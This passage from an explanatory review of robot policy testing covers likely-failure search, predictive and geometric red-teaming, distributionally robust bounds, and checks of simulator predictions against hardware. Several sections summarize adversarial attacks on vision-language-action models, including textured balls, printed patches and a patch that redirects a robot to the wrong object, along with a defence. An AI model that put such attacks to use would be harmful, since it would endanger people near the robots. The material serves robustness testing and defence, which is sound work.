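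Testers could also turn some existing searches into estimates of average failure. In *Eva-VLA*, for example, the tester can calculate the density of the search's bell-shaped distribution at every lamp setting and could use it to weight each failure. A narrow distribution would rarely sample settings far from its centre, so the tester would need to mix in random settings to cover them.

The weights also require $p(x)$, the frequency of each condition in normal use. In a simulation, $p(x)$ is known because somebody programmed it, but in a real kitchen it has to be estimated. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) uses a different sampling technique, which generates new failures by a random walk, but it also assumes that the distribution of disturbances is known. An error in $p(x)$ causes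 an error in the estimated failure rate. If glare occurs in 3% of episodes instead of the assumed 1%, the failure rate from glare is three times the estimate, however many glare trials the tester ran. A camera in the kitchen can measure how often glare occurs without the robot attempting any tasks, and 9,900 independent observations would measure a frequency of 1% with a relative standard error of 10%.

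## How can a search be kept to conditions a robot may meet?

A search with loose limits can find failures in conditions that a robot is unlikely to meet, such as a bowl standing on its rim in *Eva-VLA*. A fixed list of conditions avoids this problem but contains only changes that somebody thought of. For example, tests of listed camera angles, lamps and table textures can't reveal that a robot drops a screwdriver with a slightly thicker handle than usual.

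Researchers have tried to combine the benefits of distribution-shift tests and adversarial tests. They weight a search by how likely each event is, restrict it to changes a person would recognize, or look for the worst average performance over all distributions close to the nominal one.

### The most likely failure

A search can make almost any machine fail. A careful driver can't avoid a car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, so finding that collision tells an engineer little. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure:

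$$\max_{\delta_0,\dots,\delta_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(\delta_t \mid s_t) \qquad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

An adversary learns to choose disturbances in a simulator. At each step $t$, it receives a reward of $\ln p(\delta_t \mid s_t)$, where $p(\delta_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability density of disturbance $\delta_t$ in state $s_t$ during normal use. If the episode ends in failure, the adversary also receives a bonus. Otherwise, it receives a penalty equal to the final state's distance from a failure state. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so likelier sequences of disturbances receive more reward. With a large enough bonus, the adversary therefore looks first for any failure and then for likelier ones.

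Suppose the pushes on a walking robot follow independent normal distributions with mean zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A push of size $\delta$ then lowers the log-likelihood by $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ relative to no push. One push of $4\sigma$ lowers it by 8, while four pushes of $1\sigma$ lower it by 2, so the four small pushes are $e^6$, or about 400, times as likely. If either sequence would topple the robot, a search that favors likely failures returns the small pushes. The ETH Zurich search limited the maximum force but did not favor likely pushes, so it penalized a full-strength push at every step no more than a gentle one.

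Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a collision and tells them to climb or descend. The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres, with probabilities taken from a statistical model of radar data. In 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, the search found a near collision, defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Random simulation with the same computing time found none.

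The likelihoods also help engineers decide which failures to fix first. In one encounter between three aircraft, conflicting messages led the system to give all three the same instruction, so they came closer without separating vertically. The probability density of this sequence was billions of times that of another, in which one aircraft had to avoid others above and below it. The developers already knew about the coordination problem and were working on it.

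The ranking is only as accurate as the model behind it. In some of the near collisions, an aircraft flew level and then suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged these cases to be even rarer than their model predicted, partly because pilots get traffic alerts, which the simulator left out. An engineer who knows this can set such cases aside.

The opposite error, rating a common disturbance as too unlikely, is worse because the search may miss a common cause of failure. The method assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent. If somebody leans on a robot with a force of $2\sigma$ for 50 control steps, that assumption adds a penalty of 2 at each step, or 100 in total, which makes the event look practically impossible. A better model would treat the leaning as a single event. With either error, the search still finds a failure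 that occurs in the simulator, but it may not be the one that most needs fixing.

A very likely sequence of disturbances can also be unlike a typical one. The most probable value of a normally distributed disturbance is zero, so the most likely failure has almost no disturbance except where the failure requires it. Real episodes rarely have so little. The difference between likely and typical matters more when there are many random numbers, as in video world models, which predict what a robot's cameras will see after a given action. One such model for manipulation starts from about 50,000 random numbers. Setting them all to zero gives the highest probability density, but the model would practically never draw values close to that.

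*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches these random numbers for predictions that show a failure described in words, such as spilled coffee beans. A vision-language model scores whether the video matches the description. The search also penalizes numbers whose overall size, correlations or frequency spectrum differ from those of ordinary random noise. In driving and manipulation, the search raised the share of high-impact outcomes detected from 54% to 94%. Choosing actions that avoided the predicted failures raised a VLA's success rate from 39% to 71%. The search keeps predictions plausible only according to the world model, so it can still miss a kind of accident that the model never learned.

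### Predicting failures from edited photographs

No one has decades of data on how conditions vary in kitchens, so a tester can instead name changes that clearly could happen there and find which ones the policy handles worst. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to identify those changes without running the robot in the changed conditions.

One robot arm learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut its success rate from about 65% to about 10%, even though the demonstrations had included objects in many different places. A person standing close to the table made almost no difference.

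The method starts with photographs taken at the start of ordinary episodes. An image generator edits each one to follow a written instruction, such as "add a person near the table" or "turn the background red". It produces four versions, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all. The researchers made 100 edited images for each change.

An anomaly detector then compares each edited image with images from training. It doesn't compare pixels. It uses the policy's internal representation, a list of numbers that the network computes from the image, and measures the average distance to the 5 or 10 most similar training images. An image counts as anomalous if that distance exceeds a threshold. The predicted success rate under change $f$ is

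$$\hat S_f = 1 - \frac{\text{number of anomalous edited images}}{\text{number of edited images}}$$

The researchers set the threshold so that this formula would be correct in ordinary conditions. The policy failed in about 35% of ordinary episodes, so they chose the distance that about 35% of ordinary images exceed. The anomalous images may not be the ones from which the policy would fail, and the formula may not hold when conditions change, so the researchers had to check it on the robot.

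They tested two policies in more than 500 physical trials, with at least 20 for each policy under each of twelve changes. The changes were three colours of light, three colours of table, four distracting objects (two bins, a laptop and a candle), a person, and a different table height. One policy generated all its movements by diffusion, and the other also used a motion planner. For the policy with the planner, predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points, and the rank correlation between predicted and measured results was 0.8. For the other policy, the average error was 19 points and the correlation was 0.7.

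Some of that error comes from the physical trials, because a success rate from 20 trials has a standard error of up to 11 points. An error of 19 points is still too large for deciding whether a robot is safe to use in a given room. The ranking is more useful, since a developer can use it to decide where to collect more data.

Majumdar and colleagues used the method's predictions to choose where to collect more training data. For the policy with the planner, the method predicted the lowest success under blue light, on a blue table and at a different table height. They collected about 100 demonstrations in each of these conditions and continued training on a mixture of 80% old and 20% new data. Success rose to between two and seven times its earlier level in the three conditions, and to between two and five times under other colours of light and table, for which they had collected no data.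 It also improved in nominal conditions. In *VLA-Retain*, by contrast, training for one kind of shift often weakened a policy under others, but those shifts had less in common than blue and green light. A comparison with the same amount of data from randomly chosen conditions would show how much of the gain came from the predictions.

The method can rank only the changes on its list, and only those a camera would show. A heavy cup, for example, can look the same as a light one in a photograph. Editing the light in an image doesn't move the shadows, and an added object may have inconsistent shapes in the two cameras' images. The detector also uses only the first moment of an episode, so it can't predict errors that build up later.

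*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) extends the idea to whole episodes by generating video of what would happen. In one edited scene with the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!", the predicted video showed the gripper touching a person's hand. The researchers rebuilt such scenes with real props and saw the predicted unsafe behaviour.

### Objects with slightly different shapes

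Photographs don't help keep a search realistic when the change affects the contact between an object and the gripper. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for small changes in an object's shape that make a policy fail.

One method represents the object as a mesh of triangles and uses two sets of points on its surface, handles and anchors. The search moves the handle points and keeps the anchor points fixed. The rest of the surface follows smoothly, so a bottle may get a narrower neck but not spikes. People can choose the handle points, or a vision-language model can propose them, ranked by how plausible the resulting object would be and how likely it is to cause failure.

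Each round of the search tests many deformed objects in simulation, starting each in various poses. It keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates and then changes a random subset of their handle points. The search needs only the outcome of each trial. An optional limit caps the average distance the handle points move.

The tests covered grasping 22 household objects, opening a drawer and inserting a plug into a socket. One plug policy received measurements of the plug's position, and the other received a cloud of 3D points. The table shows how much of its original success rate each policy lost, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as a 75% loss. The capped grasping test used the model's handle points, and the other capped tests used points that people had chosen.

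| Task | Model's handle points (%) | People's handle points (%) | With capped movement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 76.3 | 63.4 | 58.3 |
| Drawer | 61.9 | 98.9 | 44.7 |
| Plug, from position | 67.4 | 74.0 | 60.9 |
| Plug, from 3D points | 77.7 | 71.7 | 43.4 |

The capped results are the most relevant to normal use, and in them the policies still lost between 43% and 61% of their success. In the uncapped grasping test, random changes to the model's handle points caused a loss of 65.1%, compared with 76.3% for the search. Most of the loss in that test therefore reflects a general sensitivity to shape rather than a rare weakness that only a search could find.

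Goel and colleagues printed some of the shapes in plastic and tested them on physical robots, with 40 trials for each plug and 20 for each household object.

| Object | Original shape (%) | Deformed shape (%) | Deformed shape after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug, first shape | 90.0 | 22.5 | 90.0 |
| Plug, second shape | 90.0 | 55.0 | 82.5 |
| Mustard bottle | 80.0 | 30.0 | not tested |
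| Screwdriver | 90.0 | 35.0 | not tested |

The fine-tuning took place entirely in simulation, where success rose from 25.0% to 87.8% on the first deformed plug and from 45.0% to 93.8% on the second. On the original shape, success fell from 96% to 87.5% for the policy fine-tuned on the first plug and stayed at 96% for the policy fine-tuned on the second. Each policy was tested on no deformed plug other than the one it had trained on, so the results don't show whether it could handle a different one.

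*Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* (Goel, 2026) comes closer to answering that question. The original search takes hours per object, which is too slow to produce much training data, so Goel trained a generator on the deformations the search had found. The generator proposes a new deformation in seconds, and its shapes caused failure for over 80% of objects it had not seen. Training a grasping policy on a mixture of these shapes and ordinary ones raised success on unfamiliar objects by up to 21% in simulation and 30% on a physical robot, compared with extra training on ordinary shapes alone.

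A robot won't necessarily meet every shape that a 3D printer can make. Household bottles vary widely, but plugs have to fit their sockets, so a badly misshapen plug is probably damaged or defective. A manufacturer could use its production tolerances to cap how far the search deforms a plug, which would limit the search to plugs that leave the factory.

### The worst average near the nominal one

The methods above return individual failures or a ranking of changes. A tester may instead want a single failure rate that allows for some error in the assumed conditions. Distributionally robust evaluation gives the largest average failure over every distribution $Q$ within a certain distance of the nominal distribution $P$:

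$$R(\rho) = \max_{Q:\; D(Q, P) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[f(x)]$$

$D$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$, and the radius $\rho$ limits that distance. When $\rho$ is zero, $Q$ has to equal $P$ and the result is nominal failure. As $\rho$ grows, $Q$ can concentrate on worse conditions, until the result is worst-case failure.

A common choice for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\ln(Q(x)/P(x))]$. It takes the logarithm of how many times as common each condition is under $Q$ as under $P$ and averages this over $Q$. Suppose a policy always fails in 1% of conditions and never in the rest. The worst $Q$ makes all the failing conditions more common by the same factor, so the calculation needs only the nominal failure rate $p = 0.01$ and the new rate $q$:

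$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} = \rho$$

With $q = 0.08$, the two terms are $0.08 \ln 8 = 0.166$ and $0.92 \ln(0.92/0.99) = -0.067$, which add up to 0.099. A radius of 0.1 nats therefore allows a failure rate of about 8%. Failing conditions become eight times as common, and all others become about 7% less common.

| Radius (nats) | Largest average failure (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 |
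| 0.05 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 22 |
| 1 | 36 |
| 4.6 | 100 |

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) gives a general bound of $\sqrt{\rho/2}$ on the change in any such average, which is 22 percentage points at a radius of $\rho = 0.1$. The exact calculation gives a much lower figure because it uses the known nominal failure rate.

If failures are spread over more conditions, with the policy failing only some of the time in each, the result can be lower than in the table but never higher. A tester can therefore use the table without knowing where the failures are. If 299 independent episodes produce no failures, the nominal failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The failure rate is then below about 8% for every distribution within 0.1 nats, and the tester can establish this without a search.

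Which of two policies is better can also depend on the radius. In the earlier example, policy A always failed in 5 of 1,000 conditions, and policy B failed 5% of the time in every condition. Changing the mix of conditions doesn't affect B, so its worst-case failure rate is 5% at any radius. A's is 0.5% at a radius of zero, passes 5% at 0.07 and reaches 6.2% at 0.1.

A radius that is too small gives false reassurance. In the building where A's five bad conditions made up a fifth of all episodes, the distribution of conditions was 0.56 nats from the nominal one. A tester who had chosen a radius of 0.1 nats would have reported a failure rate of at most 6.2%, but A failed in 20% of episodes there.

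If the radius is too large, the result reveals little about the policy. Even a radius of 0.1 greatly raises the failure rate computed for a very reliable policy. A nominal rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes 2.3%, because the divergence allows rare conditions to become hundreds of times as common. A hundredfold improvement in the nominal rate improves the result less than fourfold. A tester who can bound how much more common each condition could become will often get a more useful figure from that bound.

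Another limitation of Kullback–Leibler divergence is that it is infinite for any $Q$ that includes a condition impossible under $P$. If every cup in the test stood within a marked square, no finite radius would allow a cup outside it. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which can allow unseen conditions. This distance is the smallest average change needed to turn one distribution into the other, where the change might be measured as how many centimetres a cup moves.

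Suppose every nominal cup position is 10 cm from the nearest position where the policy fails. With a radius of 1 cm, $Q$ can move all the cups by 1 cm, which causes no failures, or a tenth of them by 10 cm, which causes 10% failure. Sinha and colleagues calculate such results by putting a price $\gamma$ on distance:

$$R(\rho) = \min_{\gamma \ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim P}\Big[\max_x \big(f(x) - \gamma\, c(x, x_0)\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

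where $c(x, x_0)$ is the cost of moving from $x_0$ to $x$. At a price of 0.1 per centimetre, moving a cup 10 cm costs exactly as much as the failure is worth. The second term is then zero and the first is $0.1 \times 1$, which gives the same 10%. The formula combines both kinds of test, since the tester draws ordinary conditions at random and then searches around each one, with a penalty for going far.

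If the inner search misses the true maximum, the result will be too low. Sinha and colleagues can guarantee that the search finds it when the loss changes smoothly with the input and the penalty for changing the input is high, which corresponds to a small radius. They also derive a certificate, an upper limit on the worst average loss, but say it may be too loose for security-critical use. A robot's success or failure doesn't change smoothly with the input, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it directly.

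Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, adapted the idea to robot training by using a smooth prediction of the outcome in place of the true outcome. They trained one network to compress each object into a short list of numbers, a second to rebuild the object from those numbers, and a third to predict from them how hard the object is to grasp. A search over the numbers then produces realistic but harder objects, such as mugs with smaller openings, which are added to the training set.

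They trained grasping policies in simulation and tested three from each method on 40 real objects. Policies trained this way picked up 39, 39 and 38 of them. Policies trained on objects made by joining basic shapes at random picked up 36 each. Policies trained with no extra objects picked up 34, 34 and 33. The random objects were more varied but less realistic.

Ren and Majumdar's work also shows why a large radius doesn't guarantee a demanding test. If the distance measures only differences in colour, even a huge radius adds no variation that matters for grasping. They dealt with this by training the network to place objects close together only if they were about equally hard to grasp. Other researchers measure distance between outcomes instead of objects. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes methods that limit how far the distribution of next states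 can move after each action, an approach that suits changes in physics such as a slippery floor.

### Who decides what is realistic?

In most of these studies, the researchers set the limits themselves. Goel and colleagues let a vision-language model choose the handle points for many objects, but it did badly on parts such as USB connectors, so people had to take over. According to *ROBOGATE* (2026), which tests robot policies before deployment, the main safety standards for industrial robots give limited guidance on validating learned policies. *ROBOGATE* takes its pass marks from industrial safety standards, but these don't determine which conditions the test should include.

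A developer who chooses the limits has an incentive to make them narrow, because a smaller set of conditions gives a lower worst-case failure rate. It helps to fix the limits before running the policy, as in *RoboCasa-Shift*. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that testers state which conditions they covered and claim robustness only for those. The robot's users often know more than its developer about the conditions it will meet. A warehouse could record its lighting, floor and objects for a month, though this would miss events that happen once a year. The tester could then check whether the chosen radius covers the difference between those records and the nominal conditions.

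Testers can require that the task be possible even when they don't know how common any condition is. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) searches for a varied set of difficult scenes and gives priority to those in which the policy still succeeds occasionally. A success proves that the scene is solvable, and a recording of it can be used as training data. But a scene in which the policy always fails gets low priority, even if a better policy could complete the task.

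Lee and colleagues solved this problem by running ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in parallel and rewarding the search only when one failed and the other didn't. From 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 near collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. A robot developer could compare a retrained policy with the previous version in the same way to find failures that the retraining introduced, but would need a separate search for failures that both versions share.

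## Do failures found in simulation occur on physical robots?

Limiting a search for failures to realistic conditions helps only if the simulator correctly predicts what the robot would do in them. Physical robots share many of the weaknesses found in simulation, such as sensitivity to camera movement, printed patches and oddly shaped objects. They also fail in some scenes where the simulated robot succeeds.

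### How simulator errors affect each test

Physical trials take time, staff and robots. According to *X2Real* (2026), laboratories also use different robots and protocols, which makes results hard to reproduce. Conditions can also drift within one laboratory. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) mentions a test site that reported a misaligned camera and objects that wore down during the evaluation. A simulator can repeat a scene exactly, without the risk that a falling robot injures someone.

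Adversarial tests depend on simulation even more, because they involve searching through many trials for dangerous behaviour. The *Eva-VLA* search used about 500 episodes to choose the settings of one lamp. At a minute per episode, that would take over eight hours on a physical robot.

Let $f_{\text{sim}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{real}}(x)$ be the probabilities that the policy fails under conditions $x$ in simulation and in reality. The error in a distribution-shift test is

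$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[f_{\text{sim}}(x) - f_{\text{real}}(x)\big]$$

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in this average. If the simulator overestimates success by the same amount in clean and changed conditions, the measured drop is still correct. A search doesn't benefit from this averaging because it selects the conditions with the highest $f_{\text{sim}}(x)$, which may be high because the policy is weak there or because the simulator is wrong.

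Suppose a physical robot always fails in 5 of 1,000 equally likely conditions. The simulator reproduces those failures but adds 10 false ones, in which the simulated gripper slides off a thin handle that a real gripper would hold. A distribution-shift test in the simulator measures a failure rate of 1.5% instead of 0.5%. An adversarial search that is equally likely to return any of the 15 failures returns a false one two-thirds of the time.

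*RADIUM* (2024) adds random noise at each step of its search for failures, which helps it avoid narrow regions where failures occur only because of quirks in the simulator. The failures it predicted for a vision-based policy corresponded to failures on hardware.

A search in simulation cannot find a failure whose cause is missing from the simulator. In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024), a policy learned in simulation to push a T-shaped block. The simulation left out the limits of the physical arm's workspace, and those limits caused additional failures that appeared only on the robot.

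### Do simulated shifts predict real ones?

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of two common robot setups. They put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and tuned the simulated joints until the arm followed recorded movements. They then tested two versions of RT-1, an early robot policy, under changes to the background, lighting, distracting objects, table texture and camera position.

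Camera position and table texture had large effects in both simulation and reality, while lighting and distracting objects had small ones. New solid table colours lowered success by 4% on the physical robot and 2% in simulation, while new table patterns lowered it by 25% and 24%. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base also seemed unusually sensitive to the look of the robot's arm. The researchers found the same weakness on the physical robot when they wrapped its arm in gift paper.

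Their aim was to rank policies correctly rather than to reproduce their exact success rates. They measured ranking errors by the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the simulator ranks } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}]$$

where $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. Swapping two policies that perform almost equally well adds little, and a correct ranking scores zero. On tasks with a drawer, the MMRV was 0.087 with no attempt to match the scene's appearance and 0.050 when the background, drawer and robot all matched. With only the background and drawer matched, it rose to 0.142, so making part of a simulation more realistic can make its ranking worse.

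The policies in that study are now old, and the good agreement may not hold for newer ones. Hickok cites a later comparison of five policies over 1,115 physical episodes, in which SIMPLER's ranking agreed only weakly with the ranking on physical robots.

Newer methods rebuild a particular scene in simulation. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOSNAP*, generate a simulated scene from a single photograph. They tested π0.5 on ten tasks, with 30 physical trials each, and found a correlation of 0.887 between simulated and physical success rates, with an MMRV of 0.0066. For π0, the correlation was 0.849 and the MMRV was 0.0500. Both correlations compare tasks for one policy, so they show that the simulator can be used to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Predictions for individual tasks could still be far off. For example, π0.5 closed a laptop in 73.3% of simulated trials but only 50.0%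 of physical ones. One possible cause is that the system uses a vision-language model to estimate each object's mass and friction.

The same study tested six changes on the physical robot. The table gives average success for π0.5 trained only on real demonstrations, with 300 trials per condition.

| Change | Success (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | – |
| Extra objects on the table | 29.0 | 3.7 |
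| Room light off | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| Tablecloth added | 25.7 | 7.0 |
| Object moved by 10 cm | 16.7 | 16.0 |
| Camera moved | 13.3 | 19.4 |
| Different starting pose | 5.7 | 27.0 |

Camera position and starting pose matter most here, as they did in simulation on LIBERO-Plus. The three smallest drops could be due to chance. Adding simulated demonstrations, some of which included these six kinds of change, reduced the average drop from 13 to 8 points, so the simulated changes were similar enough to the real ones to help with training. But Zhang and colleagues measured the agreement between simulation and reality only in unchanged scenes, so their results don't show whether a rebuilt scene would have predicted the size of each drop.

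Hickok compared policies rather than tasks, using a simulated copy of a low-cost arm. Four VLAs and a language-model agent, none trained on real data from that setup, attempted the same 45 layouts in simulation and on the physical arm. The policies ranked in the same order in both, but their success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points higher in simulation. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 56% of simulated attempts and 24% of physical ones, while MolmoAct2 succeeded in 24% and 16%, so a developer can't correct the simulated scores by subtracting the same number from each.

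Much of the gap between simulated and physical results on some tasks came from a plastic bin that was far lighter in reality than in simulation, so it was easier to knock out of place. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated episodes but only three of nine physical ones. The physical room was also new to the policies, so some of the gap may come from the changed surroundings rather than simulator error.

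### Adversarial objects and patches on hardware

Physical trials have confirmed failures found by several of the searches described earlier, including the walking robot's loss of balance and the failed grasps of 3D-printed deformed objects. For objects designed to mislead a robot through its cameras, the clearest comparison of simulation and reality is *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Yang, Liu and colleagues searched in simulation for a texture on a ball of 3 cm radius that would make two VLAs, π0 and RDT, fail when the ball was in view.

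Over 13 simulated tasks, the ball lowered average success by 39.9 points for π0 and 32.3 for RDT in tidy scenes. In scenes with random lighting, changed materials and extra objects, it lowered success by 33.8 and 31.2 points. The researchers then made a physical copy of the ball and tested it on five of the tasks with a two-armed robot. The table compares these results with those from the same five tasks in tidy simulated scenes.

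| Model | Simulation: no ball → ball (%) | Physical: no ball → ball (%) | Share of success lost, simulation → physical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 75.8 → 37.2 | 60.2 → 28.4 | 51 → 53 |
| RDT | 58.0 → 26.6 | 43.2 → 17.6 | 54 → 59 |

With the ball present, success rates fell by about four fifths as many percentage points on the physical robot as in simulation. However, both models were also less successful on the physical robot without the ball. Relative to that lower starting point, the ball reduced their success rates by a slightly larger proportion than in simulation, so by that measure the simulation did not exaggerate the weakness.

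Yang and colleagues do not report the number of physical trials. Their wrist cameras moved with the arms, so the view of the ball changed during each episode, but they did not vary the lighting systematically. They also ran no trials with a plain ball, so the ball's presence, rather than its pattern, might have caused some of the failures. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a patch with no adversarial pattern raised the failure rate in simulation from 23.5% to 39.5%.

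Tests of printed patches provide firmer numbers. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang and colleagues tested π0 policies on four tasks, including opening a drawer and stacking cubes. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested OpenVLA on two tasks. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), Wang, Xu and Li had OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl.

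| Policy and tasks | Trials per task and condition | Success without → with patch (%) | Viewpoint and lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, four tasks | 100 | 68.0 → 20.3 | Viewpoint, object positions and "sensing conditions" randomized |
| OpenVLA, two tasks | 50 | 72 → 12 and 58 → 8 | Patch kept roughly facing the camera |
| OpenVLA, duck in bowl | 20 | 95 → 25 | Lighting varied only in simulation |

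The π0 result is the strongest, because it has the most trials and the patches worked from different viewpoints. It is unclear from the study whether "sensing conditions" included lighting. None of the three results includes a physical trial with an ordinary printed picture, so they don't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of placing any new object in view.

OpenVLA succeeded in 5 of 20 duck trials (25%), compared with 1% to 10% on the four LIBERO suites under the same type of patch. Even with only 20 trials, the 95% interval of about 11% to 47% lies above the LIBERO range, so the patch was probably somewhat weaker on the physical robot. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) suggests one reason is that a physical robot smooths its movements and can partly compensate for a bad decision, though the robot still failed in all nine of that study's physical trials.

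Defences have also worked on physical robots. Wang and colleagues compare the arm position measured by the robot's joint sensors with the position estimated from the policy's image features, and suppress the parts of the image that cause a mismatch. With this defence, OpenVLA succeeded in 16 of 20 trials in which the patch was present. The transferred weight changes described earlier raised the π0 policies' average success rate from 20.3% to 45.8%.

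Making a physical robot carry out a task the attacker chooses is harder. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, a printed patch made a robot pick up a watch instead of a toy bee in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for an older method. This difference could be due to chance. The patch also stayed in one place on the wall.

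These trials show that the weaknesses exist outside simulation. But the researchers tested only objects they expected to cause failure, so the results can't reveal failures that the searches missed.

### How to check a simulator's predictions

Hickok's 225 pairs of episodes include cases that the simulator called successful.

| | Failed on the robot | Succeeded on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation | 89 | 10 |
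| Succeeded in simulation | 57 | 69 |

Of the 99 simulated failures, 90% recurred on the robot. However, 45% of the simulated successes failed on the robot, accounting for 57 of its 146 failures. A tester who repeated only the simulated failures would have missed these 57 and judged the simulator accurate.

A simulator can also predict failures that don't occur on the physical robot. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a self-driving car turning right as a pedestrian hesitated in the road, then repeated selected cases on a test track with a dummy. On the track, 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe. This simulator gave many false alarms but missed few failures, the opposite of Hickok's, so a tester can't assume which error a new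 simulator will make more often.

The check should start with a sample of the failures the search found, chosen to cover different kinds. The tester runs each one several times on hardware, alternating with runs under unchanged conditions and runs with a harmless version of the same change, such as a plain ball. Repetition matters because a policy's random choices are hard to match between simulated and physical runs, as Badithela and colleagues found. If a failure could injure somebody, the tester can use a dummy in place of a person, along with a safety stop, as in the car and walking-robot tests.

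The tester should also record how the robot fails. *RoboDojo* (2026) reports that physical trials revealed unstable and unsafe movements that success rates did not capture. If the simulated robot drops a cup and the physical one reaches for the wrong cup, the physical failure doesn't confirm the simulated one.

The next step is to test the robot under nearby conditions, because nobody can reproduce a simulated lamp or push exactly. If the robot succeeds at the predicted setting but fails with the lamp five centimetres further left, the simulation predicted a real weakness at slightly the wrong setting. If the robot fails only at one precise setting, the weakness is real but narrow. The ETH Zurich researchers made one such comparison by repeating their hardware test with smaller orientation errors.

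The last step is to test cases that the simulator calls safe. Let $s$ be the share of conditions in which the simulated robot fails, $a$ the share of those in which the physical robot also fails, and $b$ the share of simulated successes in which the physical robot fails. The real failure rate is

$$s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

Suppose a simulator predicts failure in 1% of conditions, 90% of those predictions are correct, and the robot fails in 2% of the other conditions. The real failure rate is then $0.9\% + 1.98\%$, or about 2.9%, and the simulator misses more than two thirds of the failures. Repeating only the predicted failures on the robot would measure the 90% but would not find the failures the simulator missed.

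To estimate $a$ and $b$, the tester needs random samples from each group, with cases in the proportions expected in use, so failures chosen by a search can't be included. The tester can run extra trials on cases that were only narrowly safe in simulation, where a small simulator error is most likely to change the outcome, but these have to be left out of the estimate of $b$. Showing with 95% confidence that $b$ is below 2% takes 149 randomly chosen cases that were safe in simulation, with no physical failures, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

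## Which safety questions can neither kind of test answer?

Most of these tests record only whether the robot completed its task. A robot arm that passes every test described so far, in simulation and on hardware, can put the right cup on the right shelf under different lighting, from different starting poses and with a printed adversarial patch in view. It may still knock a glass off the shelf or hit a child who reaches in to help. Safety also depends on how much harm a failure does, how often the hazard comes up and whether anyone should have given the robot that task.

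### How bad is a failure?

Task success rates don't measure whether a robot caused harm. A robot that knocks something over on the way can still count as a success, while one that stops with an empty gripper counts as a failure even though it hurt nobody. Adversarial tests search for bad conditions, but they have the same limitation because they usually count the same successes and failures as distribution-shift tests.

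*Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) examined how robots move in successful episodes. It tested two VLAs, π0.5 and VLANeXt, on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus and measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. High jerk means abrupt movement, which puts more stress on the arm. On the suite of long tasks, π0.5 succeeded more often than VLANeXt under four kinds of change, but its jerk rose more.

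| Change | Success: π0.5, VLANeXt (%) | Rise in jerk: π0.5, VLANeXt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 96.9, 79.4 | 8.2, 2.7 |
| Camera position | 49.2, 47.0 | 18.2, 4.3 |
| Starting pose | 80.8, 63.9 | 14.4, 3.5 |
| Sensor noise | 76.4, 71.3 | 16.9, 2.2 |

Each rise is relative to the same model's jerk in clean conditions, so the table doesn't show which model moved the arm more abruptly. Some of the difference may also come from counting only successful episodes. If π0.5 succeeded in difficult episodes where VLANeXt failed, those episodes would raise its average jerk. That explanation is weaker for camera position, where the two models succeeded about equally often.

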